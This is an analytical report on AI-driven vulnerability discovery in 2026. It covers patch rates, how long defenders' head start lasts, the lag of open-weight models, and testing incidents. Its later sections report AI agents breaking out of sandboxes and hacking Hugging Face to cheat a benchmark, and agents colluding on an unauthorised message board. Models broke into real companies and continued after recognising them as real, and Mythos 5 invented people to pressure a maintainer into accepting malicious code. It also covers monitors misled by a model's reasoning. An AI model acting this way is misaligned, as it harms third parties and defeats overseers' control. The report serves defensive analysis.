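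The 0.6% figure also makes the result look worse because its denominator includes flaws that nobody has reported to maintainers. Maintainers can't fix flaws they haven't been told about, so the 12% figure is a better measure of how they are doing. But an unpatched flaw leaves users just as exposed whether it is waiting with Anthropic or with a maintainer. For users, the relevant figure is patches as a share of all the real flaws the models have found, which is certainly below 12%.

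Garrity also questions how Anthropic's true positive rate could rise to 94.2% when the company had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. The definition of the rate mostly explains this. It is the share of reviewed findings that security firms confirm as real bugs, including bugs that somebody had already reported and bugs that maintainers decline to fix. A high rate therefore means that few reviewed findings are false alarms, but it doesn't mean that 94.2% of them are new vulnerabilities worth fixing.

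He attributes the jump in duplicates to delay, arguing that other people find a flaw while Anthropic delays reporting it. But Anthropic defines a duplicate on the ledger as a repeat of another of its own findings, so the increase is better evidence of poor sorting than of delay. The 18 flaws that maintainers had already patched are better evidence of delay. Anthropic had not responded to Infosecurity Magazine's request for comment when Poireault's article appeared.

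Stenberg was sceptical of the model earlier in the year. In May, Mythos Preview reported five vulnerabilities in curl, but only one was real, and its severity was low. He called the excitement around the model "primarily marketing" and saw no evidence that it found better flaws than earlier tools, according to Security Affairs' *The world’s most “Dangerous” AI, Anthropic’s Mythos, found only one flaw*. curl is a hard test because developers have examined it for years with automated tools and paid audits. Firefox is also mature and heavily tested, but the model found far more flaws there than its predecessor did. Neither project is representative of open-source software in general, most of which gets much less attention.

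### Are there fewer successful attacks?

Even a perfect count of patches would not measure whether attackers succeed less often. The nearest available data are counts of exploited vulnerabilities. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* counted 495 vulnerabilities with a CVE record (the standard public entry for a known flaw) for which the first evidence of exploitation appeared in the first half of 2026. They were 1.4% of the records published in that time, compared with 1.9% a year earlier. A lower percentage doesn't mean fewer attacks, because it also falls when researchers publish more flaws and attackers exploit the same number.

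VulnCheck found that 1,061 of the records described flaws discovered with AI tools, and attackers had exploited 14 of those flaws, or 1.3%. This is evidence against the fear that AI-found flaws are unusually dangerous once public, but it is little help in judging whether finding them prevented any harm.

By November, Garrity had counted 442 CVE records for Anthropic's findings, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had exploited two of the flaws, compared with about six expected at the general rate of 1.4%. He infers that the flaws are of little use to attackers. But a successful programme would produce the same low number, because attackers have little chance to exploit a dangerous flaw if Anthropic reports it, the maintainer patches it and users update. Many of the records are also recent, so attackers may still exploit those flaws. His count may also leave out much of what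 the partners found, since a company that fixes its own product need not credit Anthropic.

Attackers appear to be getting faster. Of the flaws exploited in early 2026, half had their first confirmed attack within 80 days of publication, compared with 120 days a year earlier, according to Joos. Rapid7 (2026), which sells security services, also reported that attackers were moving faster than traditional patch cycles in the second quarter. Neither result proves that early access failed, because attacks might have increased more without it.

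Answering that would take a comparison group. Let *E* be the number of flaws that attackers exploit in a product over six months. Researchers could compare products that their makers searched with early access to similar products that nobody searched this way, before and after April 2026:

effect = (*E*after − *E*before)searched − (*E*after − *E*before)unsearched.

A negative result would suggest that early access reduced attacks on the searched products. None of the published counts allows this calculation. It would also be hard to do well, because Anthropic chose partners whose software is unusually important. In addition, attackers who find Firefox harder to break may move to a product that nobody searched. Attacks on unsearched products would then rise, making early access look more useful than it was.

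The products that had not yet been searched would soon be searched too. During the ten days of OpenAI's kernel search, other contributors patched more than 100 other flaws of the same kind and were publicly discussing about 300 more. Some of the flaws that early access uncovered would have been found anyway, perhaps only weeks later, and in those cases early access only gave defenders that extra time.

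## How long does a head start last?

Project Glasswing's first partners had access to Claude Mythos Preview by 7 April 2026. It is harder to date attackers' first access to a comparable model, because the date depends on which later model counts as comparable.

| Release in 2026 | Days after 7 April | What could stop an attacker from using it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 23 April | 16 | OpenAI's safeguards |
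| Anthropic's Fable 5, 9 June | 63 | Anthropic's safeguards |
| Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3, August | 116–146 | Weak safeguards that users can remove |

GPT-5.5 eventually matched Mythos Preview's first result on UK AISI's simulated company network. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that it also did better on a set of capture-the-flag tasks, and concluded that the defenders' head start was "disappearing faster than expected".

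GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 were both built to refuse to help with attacks. An attacker with a good enough jailbreak might have had the full capability after 16 days, while one without a jailbreak had to wait for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The head start over attackers who depend on other people's models was therefore between 16 days and nearly five months. A state that had secretly built its own model could have had the capability sooner.

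The starting date also varies between organisations. Many of the first partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. The organisations that joined on 2 June had only 60 to 90 days before GLM-5.3 came out, and CISA had about a week less. In late April, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had urged Anthropic not to widen access, on national security grounds. Delaying wider access may have made theft or misuse less likely, but it also shortened the later partners' head start.

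### How far behind are open-weight models?

Nobody can recall an open-weight model or stop users from removing its safeguards, so the lag between the best closed and open models is a better guide to when attackers get a capability without restrictions.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that leading open-weight models are 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The institute matched new open models with older closed models that scored about as well, then counted the months between their releases. On 70 short tasks, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. For open models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months.

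AISI tested only two open models and had few simulated networks to test them on. It also made no special effort to bring out their full ability, so the true lag may be shorter. A bigger problem is that the method measures only past lags. GLM-5.2 matched closed models older than Mythos Preview, and AISI warned that this did not predict whether open models would repeat the jump Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

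In July it looked as if open-weight models might need a while to catch up with the newest closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was well below those models, although it was the best open-weight model so far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

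GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model, says that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". On a test of building exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 (Kumari, 2026, *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*). A difference that small could easily be due to chance. Anthropic has some interest in presenting the model as dangerous, because it competes with Z.ai and has called for regulation. However, CAISI had already judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

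Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates a longer lag. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier on Epoch's index of cyber ability. Six to seven months before August is January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so by this measure GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview. Both results can be right if GLM-5.3 is better at building exploits than at other cyber work. In that case, attackers may have waited about four months for a model that can build an exploit, and may have to wait longer for one that can run a whole intrusion.

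Open-weight models can also be cheaper. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with the closed models it compared. Running GLM-5.3 privately takes a lot of computing power, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*, but an attacker can rent access to the model from a hosting company. When Epoch's researchers used hosted versions to build browser exploits, no provider's safeguards stopped them.

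### Anthropic's forecasts

In April, Anthropic estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities, according to Axios. OpenAI released one, GPT-5.5, in 16 days. OpenAI must have been working on it long before Anthropic's announcement, which shows how little one developer may know about another's progress.

In June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have such models within 6 to 12 months and could release them without safeguards that prevent misuse. That period runs from December 2026 to June 2027, so it is too early to judge the whole forecast. Z.ai released such a model, GLM-5.3, within three months, if Anthropic's comparison is right. Many companies had not done so by late September, since the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored zero on the exploit tests where GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview.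 Moonshot planned to release the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

The April forecast was too slow, and the first part of the June forecast came true early. Defenders would be wise to plan for the short end of any forecast range.

### How much can defenders fix in that time?

The 63 days before Fable 5 came out were just long enough to deal with a single serious flaw. Patching one takes two weeks by Anthropic's average, and the finder usually waits another 45 days before publishing details, for a total of 59 days. A maker that needs the full 90 days would finish after Fable 5 came out but before GLM-5.3 did.

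Many partners had hundreds of flaws to fix, however, and users still had to install the patches. Here is an example with three assumptions:

- On day 0, a software maker has a list of 400 serious flaws, as many as Cloudflare found in its first month.
- The first patches come out after day 14, and the maker then releases 15 a week.
- Every 30 days, half of the machines that still lack a particular patch install it.

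The patching and installation rates are invented. By day *t*, the share of flaws with a patch is

15(*t* − 14) / (7 × 400),

and a patch released on day *s* has reached a share 1 − 2^(−(*t* − *s*)/30) of the machines. Averaging over all 400 flaws, and counting those without a patch as zero, gives the last column.

| Day | What has happened | Flaws patched | Average share of machines protected |
|---|---|---|---|
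| 16 | GPT-5.5 is out | 1% | less than 0.1% |
| 63 | Fable 5 is out | 26% | 11% |
| 116–146 | GLM-5.3 is out | 55–71% | 34–49% |
| 180 | About six months have passed | 89% | 66% |

Sixteen days is enough to disconnect exposed systems or change passwords, but hardly any patches reach users in that time. After 180 days, a third of the work is still unfinished. Open-source projects have been slower than this imaginary company and had patched only 12% of reported flaws by November.

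With a short head start, patching the most dangerous flaws first can matter more than working twice as fast. If the company doubled its patching rate, the protected share on day 63 would rise from 11% to 21%. If users installed patches twice as fast, it would rise to 16%. But if the company could identify the 40 most dangerous flaws and patch them first, it would finish them by day 33, and by day 63 those patches would have reached about 60% of machines on average.

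### When a patch shows attackers the flaw

Attackers can study a patch to find the flaw it fixes. With open-source software, they may not need to wait for the release, because developers often publish the corrected code first. Security researchers call the time between publishing the fix and getting it to users the patch gap.

Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested how well GLM-5.3 could use this gap. They gave it only information that was public when each version of Firefox came out. The model built working attacks on all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October. Visiting a malicious web page was enough to let the attacker read files from the user's computer. The model had up to 48 hours for each version, and its fastest attack took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent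 more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including setting up a realistic test environment.

For the most recent versions, GLM-5.3 needed a separate, unpublished flaw as well as the published fix. The researchers reported this flaw to Mozilla, which patched it on 27 October. Similar attacks on Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing. In a test by Anthropic, however, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash used public information about two known Chrome flaws to combine them into an exploit. Kumari reports that this took eight hours, cost $20.40 and required 20 minutes of a person's attention.

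These results weaken one of the protections in coordinated disclosure, the delay before a flaw's details are published. Waiting 45 days gives users time to update only if attackers can't work out the details from the patch. If a model can do that in a day or two, the delay protects slow users much less. Keeping the source code secret may not help for long either, because Mythos Preview could do similar work on Windows, whose code isn't public.

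A simple calculation shows when publishing a patch makes users safer. Let *q* be the chance that attackers find and exploit an unpatched flaw in a given month, and let *r* be the chance once a patch has pointed them to it. If a share *u* of users has installed the patch, the average risk changes from *q* to

(1 − *u*)*r*.

Suppose that each user's risk from a flaw is 5% before the patch (*q*). After the patch, users who update are safe from this flaw, but the risk for everyone else rises to 50% (*r*). If 70% of users have updated, the average risk is 15%, three times what it was before the patch. If 95% have updated, the average falls to 2.5%.

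During the head start that early access provides, *q* is low because attackers can't easily find the flaws themselves, while defenders are publishing patches faster than ever. Faster discovery can therefore put users who are slow to update in more danger. Holding the patches back would help only for a while, because *q* rises once attackers have a comparable model. When *q* is 30%, publishing the patch halves the average risk even if only 70% of users have updated.

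Shortening the gap makes more sense. Ament and colleagues recommend releasing fixes faster and keeping them private until they are ready to ship. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but that is still slower than GLM-5.3's attacks. While users wait for a patch, security companies can block likely attacks on the network, and OpenAI has given such companies access to its models partly for this purpose.

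### How fast are attackers in practice?

Real attacks are usually slower than these tests. Even among the flaws that attackers exploited in early 2026, the median time from publication to the first confirmed attack was 80 days. But the tests show what a determined attacker can now do, while the median partly reflects how often attackers choose to try. The figure also predates GLM-5.3's release, so a security team should still plan for attacks as fast as those in the tests when a flaw is valuable to attackers.

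Attackers were using AI before Mythos Preview existed. Booz Allen Hamilton's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in autumn 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports from August 2026 that suspected Chinese state attackers had used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country. Booz Allen sells cyber defence services, so it gains from alarm about such cases. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports more recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. It doesn't identify the models or say how much they helped, so these attacks can't show when the head start ended.

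In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considers whether the head start mattered much. Earlier in the autumn, he had argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos Preview's weights had been public in April, because GLM-5.3 had been available for over a month and little had visibly changed. He points out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use the Firefox exploit, for example, an attacker still has to get people to visit a malicious page.

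A wave of critical vulnerability disclosures and reported hacks followed, which some people called "Black October". Lambert largely stands by his argument but is nervous about it, and he now doubts that "fine" was the right word. His original point is decent evidence against the most dramatic predictions, such as instant chaos. But a month or two is too short to rule out serious harm, since criminals also need time to adopt a new tool and victims often discover intrusions late. Defenders had also had four months to patch, which they would not have had if the weights had been public in April.

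### Can defenders gain a lasting advantage?

In June, Anthropic wrote that it hoped to bring about "a permanent advantage for defenders", a far more ambitious goal than a head start of a few months.

The best argument that a head start can last is that software makers can check code before anyone else can attack it. If a model finds the flaws before the software is released, there is no patch gap, the period when a fix is public but some users haven't installed it. Makers can also use AI to rewrite old programs in languages that prevent common memory errors, which removes whole classes of flaws. And attacks on well-protected software usually need several flaws in a row, so fixing one flaw can break many attacks. For this reason, Mozilla's October patch should make later patch-gap attacks harder.

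Defenders can also get more than one head start. By the time GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, Glasswing's partners had Mythos 5. If open-weight models stay several months behind, defenders can keep searching their code with a model that most attackers don't have. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that defenders benefit from GLM-5.3's abilities too.

The main objection is that each stronger model may find flaws that the last one missed, as Mythos Preview did in Firefox after Mozilla had searched it with Opus 4.6. Defenders would then have to clear a new backlog with each generation before attackers caught up. The company in the example needs about 29 weeks to patch 400 flaws, close to the top of UK AISI's range for the open-weight lag, and its users need longer still. If a new model found another 400 every six months, the company would still be patching one batch when the next arrived.

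The pace of progress makes this worse. In December, UK AISI said it saw no evidence that the acceleration in cyber capabilities would slow. The two newest OpenAI models designed experiments and built their own tools to solve the institute's hardest range. Help Net Security reports that the institute had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges.

Whether the advantage can last depends on whether each generation of models finds fewer serious flaws than the one before. Firefox provides only two data points, and the number rose between them. Anthropic's scanner found only a few low-severity vulnerabilities in curl, which is more encouraging, but curl is unusually well tested.

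A lasting advantage seems achievable for software like browsers, which have well-funded makers and update themselves. It is much less likely for a hospital scanner whose manufacturer no longer issues updates, because each new AI model can only add to the known ways of breaking into it.

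## What has gone wrong during testing and restricted access?

Unapproved people can gain access to a restricted model long before a competitor builds a comparable one. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a small group of unapproved users gained access to Claude Mythos Preview through an outside contractor's environment, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Fortune (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that one member of the group was a contractor for Anthropic and that the group also used leaked information about the company's past practices. About two weeks later, the group still had access and had been using the model continuously, though reportedly not for cyberattacks.

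In a statement quoted in eWeek's *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of access "through one of our third-party vendor environments". The Next Web adds that Anthropic had found no evidence that its core systems were affected. The claim that the group attacked nobody therefore depends on Bloomberg's reporting.

It is unclear when Anthropic shut the group out or what it changed as a result. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and cut the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data. But the post doesn't connect the drive to the unauthorised access, and most of the work protects Anthropic's own systems, whereas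 the group got in through a vendor.

In the head-start formula, *L* is the date of a theft or leak, which for this group was the day of the announcement. Defenders kept their lead over everyone else because the group apparently didn't share its access.

### Every partner adds a way in

Each partner organisation has several accounts, some of which may belong to contractors. The risk of an intrusion grows with the number of accounts, just as it does with the number of members in a broad access programme. In an invented example, if each account has a 0.01% chance of letting an outsider in during a year and each partner has 20 accounts, the chance of at least one intrusion is about 10% with 50 partners and 33% with 200. This calculation treats the accounts as independent, although one careless vendor may serve several partners.

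The conditions for partners mostly concern identity. Anthropic checks new partners' security before admitting them, and both Anthropic and OpenAI require phishing-resistant sign-in for some of their more permissive access. This stops a thief with a stolen password but does much less against a contractor who shares legitimate access with friends. To prevent that, a developer has to limit which models each vendor's staff can reach and look for use by people who have no reason to have access. Monitoring for dangerous requests may not catch such a group either, if its members only use the model for harmless things.

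### The Hugging Face breach

In the other kind of failure, the people using the model are approved, but the model accesses systems they didn't direct it to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking challenges. The models worked as agents in sandboxes, isolated computing environments that gave them no direct internet access. They found previously unknown flaws in a service that OpenAI let them use to install software, got onto the internet, and from 11 July broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained limited private data.

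*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents meant to work separately used an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*. They also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on other services.

The agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 challenges, 198 had never been solved by an OpenAI model before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Many agents had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scorer would also check how they got it. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so a large part of the attack could not have improved their scores.

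OpenAI also admits to missing warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July didn't know how significant that activity was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June and that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI worked out four days later that its own models were responsible.

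OpenAI had not applied its monitoring of models' written reasoning to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learnt from the same incident.

Two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour. OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), so their report can't show how well the company handled the signs in May and June. California has since sued OpenAI, and the court case may reveal more about those earlier weeks than the report does. ITPro reports that the state's attorney general calls the breach one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

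### Four developers, one testing firm

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three real organisations across six of 141,006 test runs. The tests ran in an environment built by Irregular, the security evaluator that later tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access.

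- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data. It carried on after recognising that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of them at a security company.
- An internal research model broke into a third company's application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

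The two organisations that Anthropic reached before publication had not noticed anything. In a letter to Anthropic, Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest known breach, in April, had gone undetected for about three months. He also asked whether the company could confirm that there were only three breaches. Anthropic later found a fourth, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into real systems in January. The July review had missed the transcripts that showed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The January breach had gone unnoticed for more than six months, so it was fair of Casar to doubt that Anthropic could catch such breaches unprompted.

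Irregular's tests led to similar incidents with models from three other developers. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that one of OpenAI's models had broken into a real website. Meta said in early August that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service", according to Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026). Google's incident happened in May. Gemini guessed a password to get into one company and used credentials it found online to get into two more, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google says the model stopped itself each time.

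Google confirmed this only in September, after the Wall Street Journal reported it, because Google thought that incidents without harm didn't need public disclosure. Google may not have known about it in May. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Irregular says it told all the affected developers in late July. But other users of outside testing firms would have had good reason to want the information in August.

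All four developers had at least one case in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one, so they may have used the same exercise. Using one specialist firm saves each developer from building its own tests, but one fault can then affect all of them. "Misconfiguration" may not be the whole explanation. A source told Axios that the test environments had internet access for realism, and that the companies hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards (Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026)). Anthropic also mentions a misunderstanding with Irregular. If these accounts are right, the failure occurred partly because neither side took responsibility for making sure the connection was closed.

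### UK AISI's open connection

UK AISI deliberately gave agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in late July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). Anthropic's rate was far lower, at six runs in 141,006, but most of those runs presumably had no working internet connection, so the comparison is little evidence of how the models behave when they do have one.

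In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. UK AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, and stopped all the runs within about an hour. The institute has found no real-world harm, though it says harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended more on alert people than on technical barriers.

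UK AISI lists its own choices first among the causes. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. It had no monitoring designed to watch the test live, and it hadn't told the agents how they were allowed to use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't fully explain the misbehaviour.

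### What the incidents cost defenders

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. The internal ones resumed fairly soon, but outside tests of unreleased models stayed suspended for "several weeks", according to Reuters. They were running again by 31 August, so outside testers lost at most 39 days. GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, was released in August. Outside tests may still have been suspended when it gave attackers a much better tool.

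Glasswing's partners probably lost little directly. Anthropic paused evaluations, not partners' work with Mythos 5, and it even made that model available through Claude Security in August. Any harm would come mainly from later models reaching defenders late because their testing started late. OpenAI acknowledges that its own response, which included pausing some training, significantly delayed its research.

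Some defenders benefited. OpenAI told the maker of the software-installation service about the flaws its models had used. It also added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme (OpenAI, 2026), but too late for Hugging Face's first investigation, for which the company had to rely on a Chinese open-weight model.

### New rules for evaluators

Anthropic now asks every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. By default, the test environment must have no internet access, and the evaluator must verify this before each evaluation. The evaluator first has the model try to escape under close supervision, so that people can find weaknesses in the environment before starting thousands of unattended runs. The evaluator must also check that each task has a solution, state what is out of bounds, and use a live monitor that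 ends any run in which the model breaks the rules.

Anthropic wants boundaries phrased as instructions rather than claims. If a model is told "You do not have internet access" and finds that it does, it may conclude that whatever it has reached is part of the exercise. The instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open.

OpenAI is going further with its own infrastructure by moving risky work into more isolated sandboxes, designed so that breaking one component isn't enough to reach the internet. It also requires monitoring of the written reasoning in all training and evaluation that involves tools and models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Such a rule would have reversed the default on 27 June, when the people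 on call seem to have needed a reason to stop the evaluation.

Supervision of the testing firms is less settled. In August, OpenAI (2026) promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and stop conditions. Irregular is preparing a white paper on running cyber tests safely, and says it has no "current open issues", according to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). For now, developers mostly supervise evaluators through agreements with them, although the evaluators are supposed to check the developers independently.

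More outside review is coming, partly because of the White House Accord, but METR is involved in much of it. METR has examined the Hugging Face breach, has agreed to investigate Anthropic's four incidents, is discussing a review with UK AISI, and will assess OpenAI's largest training run of its kind. Anthropic has promised access to staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, which is better than the seven days OpenAI allowed. Still, relying so heavily on one reviewer carries some of the same risk as relying on one testing firm.

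### Is testing powerful models too dangerous?

Tests like these are hazardous because evaluators remove safeguards to see what a model can do, give it a difficult goal that requires hacking, and repeat this many thousands of times. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get, so an ordinary customer would have been much less likely to set off the same attack.

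The usual reply is that releasing an untested model would be worse, because developers would then discover its abilities at the same time as criminals do. A simple comparison helps. Let *t* be the expected harm from a test, *r* the chance that the test leads someone to fix a danger they would otherwise have missed, and *h* the harm that the fix prevents. The test is worth running if

*t* < *rh*.

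For a model that millions of people will use, *h* could be enormous, so even a modest *r* justifies some risk. But if nobody acts on a test's results, *r* is zero and the test only adds risk. Better containment lowers *t* while keeping most of the information, so closing the connection is much better than cancelling the test.

The main drawback of restricting internet access is that tests become less realistic. UK AISI had opened the internet connection because tests on a sealed network may underestimate an attacker who can download tools. It now expects internet access to be justified each time. Its later tests of GPT-6 Astra ran in a closed simulation and still revealed unauthorised attacks, although the model may have detected that it was in a simulation.

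The Hugging Face breach only partly fits this argument. The model mainly responsible was never meant for release, so skipping the tests would not have meant selling it untested. Its agents had also begun using the message board and reaching the internet during training, weeks before the July evaluation. Cancelling evaluations would not have removed that danger, and the case for strict containment applies as much to training as to tests.

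Mythos 5 is better evidence for the value of testing. Anthropic admits that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe, and Glasswing partners had been using the model for almost seven weeks when the agents in UK AISI's tests began approaching real people. Without those tests and the review of Irregular's tests, the partners might have discovered the misalignment themselves.

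### Which causes have the changes addressed?

| Admitted cause | Change | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| An open connection that nobody had checked | Sealed environments by default, verified before each evaluation | Outside firms have to follow the rules every time |
| Unknown flaws in the sandbox's software | Several layers of isolation at OpenAI, with repeated simulated attacks on them | A stronger model may find new flaws |
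| No live monitoring | Monitors that can stop a run or alert staff | A model's reasoning can mislead some monitors |
| Missed or unescalated warnings | Clearer authority at OpenAI to stop a run; the 30-minute rule | Staff still have to recognise a false alarm correctly |
| Impossible tasks and unclear limits | Checks that tasks are solvable; explicit boundaries | Models may ignore the boundaries |

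The network changes address the most direct cause of the Irregular cases. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the environments had been sealed as intended, and this seems right, since its models left through an open connection. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox that the company had tested, so its problem is harder to solve permanently.

The models' behaviour has improved less. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew much of that defence. When its researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model still went ahead, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about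 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. One type of monitor would have missed the original incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real.

This matters to partners as well as evaluators, because Mythos 5 runs without cyber safeguards for them too, and a security team is likely to use it on internet-connected networks. On 31 August, almost five months after the first partners got access to a Mythos model, Anthropic was still developing the equivalent practices for them.

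## Has early access prepared anyone for dangers other than hacking?

Advance notice of an AI capability could also help people who don't work on software flaws. Banks could prepare for cloned voices, DNA suppliers for disguised toxins, and cryptographers for attacks on the mathematics behind encryption. Sometimes they need to use the model itself, but more often they only need to know what it can do.

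### Cloned voices

On 29 March 2024 OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, a model that copies a person's voice from a 15-second recording. The company had built it in late 2022 but let only a small group of partners use it, because criminals could impersonate people with it. Partners had to get the speaker's consent and tell listeners that the voice was artificial. OpenAI also advised phasing out voice authentication, in which a bank's customer proves who they are by speaking.

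Banks were the obvious defenders, and they could ask customers for a passcode or a confirmation in an app instead. But none of the partners that OpenAI named was a bank. They included an education company, a health system, and a maker of communication software for people who can't speak, all of which were trying out uses for the product. Banks got one line of public advice, which they could follow without access to the model.

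The advice also came late. The start-up ElevenLabs opened its voice-cloning service to the public in January 2023, and a month later a journalist used it to get past the voice check on his own account at Lloyds Bank. Attackers could clone voices about 14 months before OpenAI's preview, so the preview gave defenders no head start. OpenAI kept one more tool off the market by withholding Voice Engine, but criminals had others.

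Some banks kept their voice checks anyway. In July 2025 Sam Altman told a Federal Reserve conference that it terrified him that some financial institutions still accepted a voiceprint for large transfers. Other banks may have dropped them, but there is no good public evidence that OpenAI's advice was the reason. Other companies were often less cautious with voice cloning than OpenAI, which still hadn't released Voice Engine generally a year after the preview. Consumer Reports examined six voice-cloning products in early 2025 and found that four had no technical way to ensure the speaker had agreed to the cloning.

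### Biology

The defenders in biology include companies that make DNA to order, vaccine developers, hospitals and public health agencies. AI developers have mostly dealt instead with researchers whose legitimate work the safeguards would block. In 2025 OpenAI set up a special access programme for vetted institutions in biodefence and the life sciences. Anthropic, which introduced stricter biology filters with Claude Opus 4 that May, allowed exemptions for vetted customers.

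Like Trusted Access for Cyber, these programmes let vetted people continue useful work while the public version becomes more restrictive, and some of that work may eventually produce a treatment. But there is no well-documented case of approved access to these models leading to a specific defence, such as a better rule for screening DNA orders.

Government tests have a similar limit. A high score, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's on DNA and protein sequences in 2024, may help a developer strengthen its safeguards, but a vaccine maker can't learn from it which virus somebody might use the model to make.

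The best example of advance notice in biology came from Microsoft and didn't involve early access to a restricted model. DNA suppliers check each order against lists of dangerous sequences before filling it. From 2023, Microsoft researchers used AI protein-design tools, many of them openly available, to redesign 72 toxins and other dangerous proteins. They produced more than 70,000 variants that had different sequences but might still work. Many got past the suppliers' screening software.

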